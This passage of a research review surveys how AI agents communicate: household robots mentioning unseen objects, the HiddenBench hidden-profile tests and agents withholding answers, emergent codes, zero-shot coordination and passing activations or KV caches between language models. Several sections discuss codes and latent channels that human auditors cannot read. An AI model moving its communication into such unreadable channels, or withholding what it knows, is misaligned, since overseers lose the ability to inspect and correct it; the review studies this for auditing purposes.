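The sample may also be smaller than reported. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür give 80 episodes for the comparison in the table, but no whole number of successes out of 80 gives a rate of 0.706. All five success rates fit 51 episodes, with 36 successes in silence and 27 with costed messages. If there were 51 episodes, the main result is a difference of nine successful episodes.

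Duplicated effort may not have hurt the silent robots much, because each task allowed 10,000 simulator steps. Two robots that both try to do everything waste time, but they don't have to rely on each other's reports, as robots that divide the work do. In several conversations, one robot announced that a phase was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped with the task unfinished. In the silent runs of the same tasks, the robots kept going and finished.

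Dialogue sometimes worked as intended. In the pineapple task, the talking pair met all of the conditions, compared with a third for the silent pair. One robot put the pineapple on a kitchen counter, told its partner which counter it was, and gave the exact command for placing the food beside it.

### Measuring whether two pictures converge

To find out whether messages brought the robots' pictures closer together, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compared sets of rooms, furniture and objects. Let *V*₀ and *V*₁ be the sets of things that each robot has seen so far. *Observation convergence* is the number of things both have seen divided by the number that at least one has seen:

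OC = |*V*₀ ∩ *V*₁| / |*V*₀ ∪ *V*₁|

Each robot also has a belief set, *B*₀ or *B*₁, which contains everything it has seen and everything its partner has named in messages to it. *Belief convergence* is the same fraction for these sets:

BC = |*B*₀ ∩ *B*₁| / |*B*₀ ∪ *B*₁|

The difference BC − OC should measure how much conversation adds to what the robots see for themselves. When they don't talk, it is always zero, because their belief sets contain only what they have seen.

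Suppose a house contains six things. The finder has seen the cup, the desk, the lamp and the sofa. The washer has seen the lamp, the sofa, the kettle and the plate. The two agents have seen two of the same things, out of six in total, so OC is 0.33. Now the finder sends a message, and the washer does not reply.

| Things the finder names | Finder's belief set | Washer's belief set | BC | BC − OC |
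|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0 |
| Cup and desk | 4 | 6 | 4/6 = 0.67 | +0.33 |
| Cup, desk and two invented things | 4 | 8 | 4/8 = 0.50 | +0.17 |
| Cup, desk and eight invented things | 4 | 14 | 4/14 = 0.29 | −0.05 |

The real robots fit the case in the last row. When messages carried a penalty (sparing), OC was 0.67 and BC was 0.51. When the researchers excluded everything that neither robot had seen by the time it was named, BC minus OC rose from −0.15 to +0.19. They concluded that conversation would have aligned the robots' beliefs if invented things had not cancelled the gain.

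Much of this result comes from how BC is defined. A thing the finder invents enters the washer's belief set but not the finder's own, so it counts as a disagreement even if both robots believe in it. If the finder believes what it says, its invented things belong in both sets. BC in the last two rows of the table then becomes 6/8 = 0.75 and 12/14 = 0.86, and invention appears to bring the robots closer together. Invention has the same effect under the published definition whenever the washer repeats the invented name in its reply. Measuring agreement is therefore not enough to tell a shared error, such as the false kettle, from success. Someone must also compare the robots' beliefs with what is in the house.

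An invented thing should count as the sender's belief only if the sender believes it exists, and the kettle episode showed that the message alone can't settle that. The +0.19 figure has a similar weakness. Naming something the sender has seen can only add to what the robots have in common, so the corrected difference could never have been negative, and only its size is informative.

The claim that the robots often talked about things they had not seen does not depend on these definitions. Neither robot had seen the thing mentioned in 337 of 511 mentions (66%) with costed messages and 245 of 375 (65%) with free messages. Only 12% of mentions with costed messages and 8% with free messages were of something the sender had seen and the receiver had not. However, the "seen by neither" count includes more than invented things. For example, a plan to fetch a lamp that the instructions mention counts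 if the robots have not found the lamp yet. The count also relies on the last saved copy of each robot's graph, which may be out of date. In the successful pineapple task, three of the seven mentions in the two most useful messages counted as "seen by neither".

The researchers also tested whether robots chose to mention what their partner didn't know, which is close to what FIPA's rule for "inform" requires. The score was the share of mentions that were new to the receiver minus the share of everything the sender knew that would have been new. A sender that picked things to mention at random would score about zero. The robots scored −0.085 when messages carried a penalty and −0.232 when they didn't, so they mentioned things their partner already knew more often than a random sender would. Without the penalty, they often repeated the same status report almost word for word.

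Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute the lost tasks to false references. The results for free messages do not fit that explanation well. With free messages, BC was only 0.05 below OC, a much smaller gap than with costed messages, but the robots completed fewer tasks. None of the five conditions tested the explanation directly by removing mentions of unseen things before they reached the partner and letting the robots carry on.

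### When the facts are split among agents

The household study combines conversation with exploration and long plans. A simpler test is to distribute all the necessary facts among the agents and see whether they put them together. Social psychologists have used such tests, called *hidden profile* tasks, on people since the 1980s. The facts that everyone has point to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what each member alone knows.

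In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) turned this method into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. All of them know that West City lies across a bridge, that East Town lies through a tunnel, and that North Hill has a driveway and some walking trails, but a mudslide has blocked the trails. Each leader also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill as the only open route.

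The researchers wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. They kept 57 of the generated tasks, which GPT-4.1 agents got right at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when they had only their own share. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. The agents took turns speaking, one or two sentences at a time, and nobody told them that the others had different facts.

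After discussion, 30.1% of agents chose correctly on average, compared with 80.7% when a single agent had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at 67.1%. Models that reasoned well alone did not reliably do well in groups. People also found the tasks hard. In 24 groups of four people working on the three handwritten tasks, discussion raised accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 0.8% to 23.3% for GPT-4.1.

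Li and colleagues then changed how the agents communicated, to find out whether they failed to disclose facts or failed to reason from them. These runs used 18 of the tasks:

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds in which each agent gives one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
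| Every agent's first message contains all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Agents could usually draw the right conclusion once all the facts were in the conversation, so most of the loss in accuracy came from facts that nobody mentioned. In separate tests on the three handwritten tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that others might hold different information raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Larger groups did worse, with discussion improving accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven.

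The transcript of a failed discussion can look like sensible agreement, because the agents cite real facts and reach a consensus. An auditor can check every statement and still miss the error. To find the error, the auditor needs to see what each agent knew at the start.

### Newer models and better-run discussions

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, repeated the ordinary HiddenBench discussion with 15 models, several of them newer or much smaller than those in the original study. On average across models, 30% of agents voted correctly after discussion, compared with 72% when they had all the facts. The 30% figure is close to the original study's 30.1%, but this is partly a coincidence because the models differ. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, also showed a large gap, scoring 47% after discussion and 93% with all the facts.

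The main experiment added a controller, a program that chooses who speaks next after each message and what to ask them for. The simplest version follows fixed rules. If the agents are confident but have heard little new evidence, the controller asks one of them to challenge the leading answer. If they are repeating themselves, it asks the agent that has spoken least for a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned. Groups with this controller reached the right decision in 84% of tasks, compared with 29% in ordinary discussion and 73% when every agent had all the facts and voted without discussion. Asking for an unmentioned fact tells the agents that such facts may exist, which the original test was designed to hide. The improvement supports the view that getting agents to disclose what they know is the main obstacle, but it does not show that they would have asked for these facts without prompting.

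Mansuri and colleagues ran HiddenBench in August and September 2026 on nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and told the agents from the start that each of them held private information. Discussion then brought large gains. In each round, the researchers also asked every agent for a private answer. They counted an agent as withholding if it privately disagreed with the majority but published the majority's answer.

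Their mathematical model predicts when a correct minority can win over a group that starts out wrong. Let *a* be the chance that an agent that withholds its answer also adopts the majority's answer in private. Let γ be the net rate at which agents that see disagreement move towards the right answer. The minority grows only if agents withhold less often than a critical rate:

critical rate = γ / (γ + *a*)

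If γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the critical rate is 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. On HiddenBench and a set of medical diagnoses, discussion helped less the further a group's withholding rose above its own critical rate, as the model predicts. The pattern was unclear on a third benchmark, which used multi-step questions.

In a follow-up with four models, the researchers also directly controlled whether agents withheld their own answers. When they made every dissenting agent publish the majority's answer, discussion brought almost no gain. Making every agent publish its own answer helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private. Those three could still have withheld evidence, though.

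The communication channel also matters a lot. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) simulated social networks in which agents passed on content through a recommendation feed and could not broadcast to everyone. With one of the two model families tested, the networks almost never recovered the unshared facts.

### What a message has to contain

Agents can report their beliefs accurately and still fail to share what matters. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of one agent that knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another that knows which type the shop delivered. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can say only that the chance of a match is 50%, whatever it has seen. They learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but would know the answer if they exchanged the types. A log of the estimates would show the agents agreeing,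 even though together they had enough information to settle the question.

In a test with 60 such orders, which also involved capacity and temperature limits, the best mathematical way of combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while forwarding the facts gave 60. Two of the three models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so for them the loss came entirely from sending probabilities instead of facts.

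Asking for the relevant fact first can be less wasteful than sending every fact. In another test, one agent had an error code and the other had a manual with 16 or 64 entries, and their messages could total at most 64 tokens. Two Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when the agent with the code spoke first, but only 74 when the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code.

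Packing the manual into hexadecimal, where each character stands for four yes-or-no entries, removed this advantage because the whole manual then fitted into one message. With 1,024 entries and a larger message limit, the complete manual still arrived, but the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly until Chu and Shen allowed it eight times as much reasoning. The packed message is still text, but a person can't learn anything from its letters and digits without knowing the agreed order of the entries.

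## Codes and predictive models that agents learn by training together

Chu and Shen's packed manual looked meaningless, but anyone who knew the order of its entries could have unpacked it. A code that agents develop during training may have no such key, because nobody chose what its symbols mean. In research on *emergent communication*, an experimenter gives neural networks a communication channel and a shared reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the networks until their messages help them earn the reward.

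### A signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described signalling games in 1969 to explain how signals can gain meanings without anyone agreeing on them first. A simple version for two networks works like this:

1. The sender sees an object, such as a red cup.
2. The sender emits a message, which is a short string of symbols. At first its choice is random.
3. The receiver sees only the message and chooses one of the possible objects.
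4. If the receiver picks the right object, both networks get a reward, and the algorithm makes that message and that choice more likely in the same situation. If not, it makes them less likely.

After many rounds, the networks usually settle on a code. Suppose there are four objects, and each message consists of two letters from a, b, c and d. Here are two codes they might reach:

| Object | Code 1 | Code 2 |
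|---|---|---|
| Red cup | ac | ab |
| Red plate | ad | cd |
| Blue cup | bc | dc |
| Blue plate | bd | ba |

In code 1, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the kind of object. In code 2, every letter appears in one message for a red object and one for a blue object, and in one for a cup and one for a plate. No letter means "red" or "cup", so each message is just a name for a whole object. Both codes earn the full reward.

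Code 1 is *compositional*, which means that the meaning of a message follows from its parts and their arrangement. If the agents start using "cc" for a green cup, an onlooker can predict that a green plate will be "cd". In code 2, the message for a green cup would give no clue to the message for a green plate. There are 43,680 ways to give the four objects different two-letter messages. Only 288 of them use one position for the colour and the other for the kind of object, and the reward does not favour those 288 over the rest.

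### Early tests of whether codes have parts

By 2017, several research groups had reported that networks trained in such games developed languages people could interpret. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tested when this happens. The agents' world had 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent saw an object, and the other had to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the second agent asked a question with one symbol and the first answered with one symbol.

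| Limits on the agents | Correct on new objects | What the symbols meant |
|---|---|---|
| 64 question symbols and 64 answer symbols | 25.6% | Pairs of answers named whole objects, and the questions hardly mattered |
| 3 question symbols and 12 answer symbols | 38.5% | An answer's meaning depended on the task and the round |
| 3 question symbols and 4 answer symbols, with no memory of the first round for the answering agent | 74.4% | Each question asked for one attribute, and each answer gave its value |

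The agents got every training object right in all three conditions, so their reward did not show which code they had learned. Only in the last condition could a person write a short dictionary of the code. Symbol 1, for example, meant "blue" in reply to a question about colour and "triangle" in reply to one about shape. The experiment directly tested pushing a code towards the structure of human language, and this worked fairly well. But the last condition reduced both vocabulary and memory, so the results do not show how much each change contributed. The researchers also knew that the world had three attributes with four values each, and they matched the number of symbols to it. Designers of agents for a real house would not have a complete list of attributes and values.

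Agents can also describe new objects successfully in a code that has no clear parts. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, used objects with two to four attributes, each with between 4 and 100 possible values, and had the receiver rebuild the object from the message. One of their measures, *positional disentanglement*, tests whether each position in a message gives information about a single attribute:

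posdis = average over positions *j* of [*I*(*s*ⱼ; *a*₁) − *I*(*s*ⱼ; *a*₂)] / *H*(*s*ⱼ)

Here *s*ⱼ is the symbol in position *j*, *I* measures how much that symbol reveals about an attribute, and *H* measures how much the symbol varies. *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two attributes the symbol reveals most about. Code 1 above scores 1, and Code 2 scores 0 because each position reveals as much about colour as about the kind of object.

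In the setting that the researchers examined most closely, objects had two attributes with 100 values each, and messages had three symbols from a vocabulary of 100. Codes with more than 98% accuracy on new combinations of values scored from 0.02 to 0.72 on one measure of compositionality. They scored from 0.11 to 0.64 on an older measure, which checks whether similar objects get similar messages. Accuracy on new combinations was significantly correlated with any measure of compositionality in only four of 141 settings.

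One code scored 0.05 even though the receiver decoded its messages with over 99% accuracy. When the researchers kept one position of the messages intact and shuffled the others, the receiver identified either attribute at most 8% of the time. An auditor who tried to translate this code symbol by symbol would therefore learn almost nothing about what the messages mean.

Chaabouni and colleagues also found that new receivers learned the more compositional codes faster. But Kharitonov and Baroni built codes by hand and showed that networks can learn a non-compositional code as fast as a compositional one, or faster (*Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, 2020). So a code that other networks learn easily may still be unreadable to people.

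### Codes in recent systems

Codes similar to those in the small early games also appear when the message has to convey a rule. In Capone's *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026), a speaker network receives a few examples of a transformation of a coloured grid, such as a rotation followed by a change of colours. It sends eight symbols from a vocabulary of 32 to a second network, which must apply the transformation to a new grid without access to the examples.

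On three-step transformations absent from training, the second network got the whole grid right 15.8% of the time when the speaker learned from reward alone. This rose to 19.1% when the second network's error signal passed back through the symbols to the speaker, and to 19.2% when a list of numbers replaced the symbols. The codes carried information about new combinations, but positional disentanglement was near zero. The message for a two-step transformation contained the usual message for one of its steps at most 4% of the time.

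Capone then trained a new second network on the messages of a speaker that had stopped learning. This network solved 11 to 12% of the new transformations with the code learned from reward, compared with 0.4% when the messages were shuffled between tasks. An auditor could use the same method to test whether unreadable messages carry information about a particular subject. The new network would not explain the code, and the auditor would have to know which subject to test for. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that codes might even mark distinctions people have no concept for.

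Training on reward can also produce a code that conveys almost nothing. When the speaker was trained on all the transformations from the start, it often sent nearly the same message whatever it saw, and accuracy fell to 2.3%. The second network learns to ignore such a message, so the speaker then gains no reward by varying it. Starting with single-step transformations prevented this, as did adding a reward for messages that depend on what the speaker sees.

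Language models already know English, but they may abandon it when their messages must be short. In *GlossoGen* (2026), Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues had one agent observe a sick alien and another look up the treatment, which changed every round. The agents were not trained during the experiment, so they could adapt only by using earlier rounds in their context. They had either 2,000 or 150 characters for their messages in each round, and in some runs they could discuss their performance freely between rounds.

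When allowed 2,000 characters, agents built on GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed in English and succeeded 92.1% of the time. When allowed 150 characters and discussion, they often developed codes. One pair wrote "@L12gA" as an instruction to sound a gentle tone near all six faces of the alien for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Most attempts failed even with these codes, but agents that could not hold discussions did worse. Two weaker models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, did not develop codes.

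These codes were partly compositional, and agents could sometimes interpret combinations they had never used. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that most people would struggle to read the codes, but they did not test human readers. They measured how poorly an English language model predicted the messages, a measure that also rises for ordinary abbreviations. New agents learned some of the codes from up to ten rounds of messages and actions, without seeing the discussions in which the original agents settled what their terms meant. An auditor could learn them the same way, and more easily with access to those discussions.

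The larger character limit kept the agents writing in English without any special training, which makes it the simplest of these methods for keeping messages readable. Other ways of improving a code can make it less readable. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which receivers could signal that they had not understood. The agents then handled new objects better, but their codes became less compositional.

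### Why partners fail with strangers

Two agents that train together can settle on any convention that works for them, and another pair may settle on a different one. Hanabi agents, such as those trained with the Bayesian Action Decoder, may therefore misread hints from a partner trained separately. *Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of training agents that can work with a new partner the first time they meet.

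*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1 point, matching on the tenth scores 0.9, and failing to match scores nothing. In *self-play*, where an agent trains with a copy of itself, the pair settles on one of the nine and scores 1 every time. But two agents from separate training runs may have settled on different levers. If each is equally likely to have chosen any of the nine, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points.

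Other-Play trains each agent with a partner whose labels have been randomly changed in ways that leave the game the same. If *J* is the expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies, and φ is such a relabelling, the two methods maximise:

- Self-play: *J*(π₁, π₂)
- Other-Play: the average over all φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

Relabelling can swap any of the nine equal levers, so an agent that pulls one of them matches its partner only one time in nine. Relabelling can't move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever pays that amount. Agents trained by Other-Play therefore choose the 0.9 lever and score 0.9 with a partner they haven't trained with. Other-Play also discourages a Hanabi convention such as "a hint about red means discard", since the partner may see the red cards as blue.

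Hu and colleagues report that Other-Play agents scored higher than self-play agents with independently trained partners in Hanabi and, in preliminary tests, with people. But Other-Play agents can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two agents get a reward only if they pull the same lever, and there are three levers, two worth 1 and one worth 0.5. If both agents choose at random between the first two, they average 0.5, the same as if both always pull the third. The two strategies are therefore equally good under Other-Play, but an agent using one will never pull the same lever as an agent using the other. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prove that Other-Play is not optimal in general because of ties like this. They add a tie-breaking rule, but note that zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid relying on such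 arbitrary choices.

An auditor with black-box access can look for private conventions by pairing every agent with every other and recording the scores in a table called a cross-play matrix. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses one to identify which agents are compatible. Low scores between agents that do well with their own partners suggest that their conventions differ, but do not show what those conventions are. *The Convention Gap* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments that agents that score well with other AI systems do not necessarily score well with people.

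Another method, off-belief learning, makes the meaning of actions easier to follow. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), the first level of off-belief learning trains agents to interpret past actions only by their literal content. An agent given a hint about red then learns only which cards are red, so an onlooker who knows the rules can work out what the agent learned. Other-Play does not guarantee this, because it removes only the conventions that depend on interchangeable labels.

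### Learning to predict as a team

Agents that act over many steps can also learn to predict what will happen. A learned world model is often a network that takes a summary of the current situation and a possible action, and computes a summary of the next situation. Each summary is a list of numbers called a *latent state*. During training in a simulator, the algorithm can use information that no single agent has, such as the true positions of everything in the house. At run time, each agent has only its own observations and any messages from its partners.

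The agents could tell each other what they have seen or what they intend to do. An observation such as "the cup is in the drawer" helps a partner with any plan that involves the cup. A plan such as "I'm going to the study" is more useful for avoiding duplicated work, but it may leave out why the sender is going there. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) tested plan messages on a grid task in which two agents had to reach two different goals and each could see only two cells away.

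An agent makes a plan message by imagining three steps ahead. At each step, it uses its own policy to choose an action and predicts the next latent state. Another network then compresses the imagined states into eight symbols, each with eight possible values. The researchers compared plan messages with a one-bit message whose meaning the agents learned from reward, and with no messages.

| Message | Success on a 10 × 10 grid | Success on a 15 × 15 grid |
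|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Learned one-bit message | 30.8% | 12.2% |
| Compressed plan | 99.9% | 96.5% |

Despite the title, no agent in the comparison sent its observations, so the results do not show that plans are better than observations. The plan message also holds 24 bits, while the learned message holds 1. Extra capacity alone did not help agents that learned from reward, since larger learned messages mostly failed to reach even 1% success. But 24 bits are enough to give three positions on the larger grid, so the sender could have used them to report its own position and any goals it had seen.

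A person can't read the eight symbols because the agents learned their meanings. With white-box access, an auditor could read the three imagined actions, such as "up" or "left", but would still need to compare them with what the agent did next. The training that Hill and colleagues describe rewards success in the task and has no separate step that corrects imagined states against real ones, so the "plan" could be a useful signal even if it isn't an accurate forecast.

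Agents can also learn from shared information during training and send nothing at run time. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called IWoL (interaction-world latent), in which each agent turns its own observation into a latent state. During training, one decoder learns to rebuild information about the world that the agent can't see, such as its partners' full states, and another learns to rebuild the messages that a communication network produces. Reducing the decoders' errors trains the agent to put as much of this information as it can into its latent state. In the implicit version, the agents then work without the decoders or any messages.

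The researchers tested IWoL on ten simulated tasks involving cars, mobile robots, four-legged robots and robot hands, with four training runs per method. These are some of the success rates, compared with the best of four other methods on each task:

| Task | Implicit IWoL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Eight cars cross an intersection | 97.1% | 97.7% |
| Five cars share a parking lot | 63.7% | 55.3% |
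| Two four-legged robots pass through a narrow gate | 96.4% | 57.2% |
| Two four-legged robots herd sheep | 48.2% | 16.8% |
| Two robot hands throw and catch | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Lee and colleagues report that the implicit version also beat a message-sending version on seven of the ten tasks. On those tasks, the agents could apparently infer enough from what they saw. But an agent's latent state depends on its own observations, so it can't contain anything those observations give no hint of. The washer might learn in training that cups are often in the study, but it would not know that the finder had just put one in the drawer.

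An auditor with white-box access could keep the world decoder after training and use it to translate an agent's latent state into physical quantities. This would show what information is present, though not whether the agent uses it. The translation can also mislead when the agent is uncertain, because training on squared error pushes the decoder towards the average of the possibilities. If a partner is equally likely to be at either end of a corridor, the output that minimises the expected error is the middle, even though the partner is at one of the ends.

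## Passing internal states directly between language models

Copies of one language model can communicate by passing activations or KV caches to each other. The receiver continues as though it had computed them itself. Researchers call this *latent communication*. It can work without the joint training that networks need to learn a shared code.

The main advantage of passing internal states is speed. To send text, a model has to write one token at a time, with a full pass through its layers for each, and the receiver then has to read the result. A cache also covers everything the sender has read, so the sender can't leave out an important fact, as agents often did in the HiddenBench discussions. The drawback is that people can't read a cache as they could a text message.

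Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, compares 18 methods by three design choices. For the two robots, the choices would be:

- **What the finder sends.** It could send one activation, or the KV cache for everything it has read.
- **Which parts of the two models correspond.** Copies of one model need no conversion. Different models may have different numbers of layers and use their numbers differently, so engineers usually train a converter. This can work only if the models' internal spaces are alike to some degree, which the next section examines.
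- **How the washer merges what it receives.** It could overwrite some of its own numbers, add the new ones to them, or place the finder's cache in front of its own, as if it had read the finder's text first.

### Merging one activation into a paused model

In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025), model A has information that model B needs to answer a question, and A sends B very few of its activations.

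1. Model A reads its prompt as far as layer *k*. Its activation there for the last token is *a*.
2. Model B reads its own prompt as far as layer *j* and pauses. Its activation for the last token is *b*.
3. The software replaces *b* with *f*(*a*, *b*), which can be the sum *a* + *b*, the mean ½(*a* + *b*), or just *a*.
4. Model B continues from the next layer and writes its answer.

In one test, A read a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and B had to name the country she was in. In another, A read a few facts about three companies, and B had to pick one to invest in. A and B were copies of the same Llama model, and the merge took place after layer 26 in both.

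| Correct answers | Countries, 3B model | Countries, 8B model | Companies, 3B model | Companies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 0% | 2% | 38.6% | 54.3% |
| Text message | 69% | 77% | 74.3% | 85.7% |
| Sum | 34% | 71% | 50.0% | 85.7% |
| Mean | 36% | 70% | 80.0% | 92.9% |
| Overwrite *b* with *a* | 78% | 83% | 90.0% | 95.7% |
| One model reads both prompts | 84% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

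Ramesh and Li suggest that overwriting works best because a sum is about twice as large as the activations B normally handles. B can do without its last activation because its activations for earlier tokens still contain most of its question. The comparison slightly favours activations, because the researchers chose layer 26 by trying many pairs of layers on these same two games. With the 8B model, overwriting beat text by six questions out of 100 on one game and seven out of 70 on the other.

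They also gave a 3B and an 8B model the same questions, so neither was given facts the other lacked, and compared merging with a two-round debate in text. On samples of 100 questions from each of seven benchmarks, merging was more accurate on five, equal on one, and less accurate on grade-school maths (64% against 75%). The paper's headline gain of "up to 27.0%" is a relative figure for formal logic, where accuracy rose from 37% to 47%. Merging was also more accurate on 48 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

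Merging used less than a quarter of the computation that sending text did. It takes only part of one pass through A, while a text message of *M* tokens takes *M* passes through A and adds *M* tokens to what B has to read. But one activation has a fixed length, 4,096 numbers in the 8B model, however much A has read. That was enough for a sentence about Alice, but it may not be enough for everything the finder saw while searching a house.

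### Fusing the caches of two models

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, send the whole KV cache, and the two models can differ in size and maker. Both models read the same question. A trained network, the fuser, then combines their caches:

new *R*ₙ = *R*ₙ + *F*ₙ(*R*ₙ, *S*ₘ)

*R*ₙ is the receiver's cache at layer *n*, *S*ₘ is the sender's cache at the matching layer *m*, and *F*ₙ is the fuser for that layer. The software matches the two models' layers from last to first until one model has none left. If the models split words into tokens differently, it pairs each receiver token with the sender token that covers most of it. A learned gate controls whether anything is added at each layer.

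Both language models stay fixed while the fuser is trained on 500,000 examples of questions and responses to reduce the receiver's error in predicting each next token of the response. Keeping the receiver's own cache was essential. When the converted cache replaced it, accuracy averaged 21% on four multiple-choice tests, which is no better than guessing. Adding the fuser's output to the receiver's cache raised accuracy to 45%, and adding the gate raised it to 48%.

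The main experiment used a small receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, with three senders. Fusing caches scored 5.4, 4.2 and 3.1 percentage points higher on average than sending text messages, and was 3.5, 1.5 and 14.4 times as fast. The largest speed-up came with a sender that had not been trained to follow instructions and took a very long time to write its messages. In a more typical case, text took 1.6 seconds per question, including 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token message, while fusing took 0.45 seconds.

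The accuracy gain has less to do with communication than it seems. Fu and colleagues also trained the receiver alone on the same data, and trained a fuser for two copies of the receiver. These are the averages over the four tests:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after training on the same data | 41.5% |
| Text message from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6% |
| Fused caches, with a copy of the receiver as sender | 46.4% |
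| Fused caches, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender | 48.0% |

Fusing the cache of a copy of the receiver produced 9.5 of the 11 points gained, even though the copy has no information that the receiver lacks. Using a different model as the sender added only about 1.5 points. The fuser adds 478 million trained weights to the receiver's 596 million, and the text condition had no comparable training. The experiment therefore shows that a receiver can use a converted cache, but not whether caches are a better channel than text. Fu and colleagues also report that a sender that misinterprets the question can lead the receiver to a wrong answer.

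### A working memory made of caches

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which agents both reason and communicate without text. The agents are copies of one model with different instructions, for example a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, and the system requires no training.

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions.
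2. Normally it would turn its last-layer activation *h* into a token and read that token back in. Instead, the software converts *h* directly into an input, *e* = *hW*ₐ, and feeds it back. The planner repeats this for up to 80 "latent steps".
3. The software copies the planner's KV cache from every layer. This cache covers both the text the planner read and its latent steps.
4. It places that cache in front of the critic's, so that the critic's keys become [*K*₁; *K*₂] and its values [*V*₁; *V*₂]. The critic then takes its own latent steps.
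5. The process continues down the line, and only the solver writes text.

The matrix *W*ₐ is needed because a last-layer activation doesn't look like the inputs that the model's first layer expects. The model already has a matrix *W*in that turns tokens into inputs and a matrix *W*out that turns last-layer activations into a score for each token. *W*ₐ approximately undoes the second and applies the first:

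*W*ₐ ≈ *W*out⁺ *W*in

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. Without this conversion, accuracy fell by 2.3% to 5.3% on three tasks.

The tests covered nine benchmarks in maths, science, medicine, common sense and programming. LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as the same agents communicating in text, and generated 71% fewer tokens with the agents in a line and 84% fewer with specialists reporting to a summariser. The abstract's "up to 14.6% higher accuracy" is a comparison with a single model. Against agents using text, Zou and colleagues report average accuracy gains of 2.8% for agents in a line and 4.6% for specialists with a summariser. The gain for agents in a line is smaller in percentage points, averaging about 1.5 across the 24 published comparisons for Qwen3 models. LatentMAS was ahead in 18 of these, level in two and behind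 in four. Speed is therefore the better-supported benefit, with accuracy about the same or slightly higher.

### When the receiver has not seen the question

Fu and colleagues let both models read the same input, but the finder and the washer need to communicate because one has seen something the other hasn't. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters. They passed KV caches between two copies of Qwen3-4B, blanking out all but a chosen number of the cache's 288 groups of keys and values.

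When the receiver could read the question, it needed very little of the cache. With 10 of the 288 groups, it solved 88.3% of grade-school maths problems, compared with 91.7% with all of them. When it had only the cache, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups. A test in which both agents see the question can therefore make a poor channel look adequate.

For different models, Chen and colleagues built a converter, or adapter, that translates every group. Keys also encode each token's position, in a way that varies between models, so the adapter removes the sender's position code, converts the content and applies the receiver's code. Training has two stages. Both models first read the same text, and the adapter learns to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed for itself, by reducing

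*L* = Σ ( ‖*K̃* − *K*‖² + ‖*Ṽ* − *V*‖² )

over all layers and groups, where *K̃* and *Ṽ* are the converted keys and values and *K* and *V* are the receiver's own. The adapter then trains on getting the receiver to produce correct answers, sometimes with the question in view and sometimes without.

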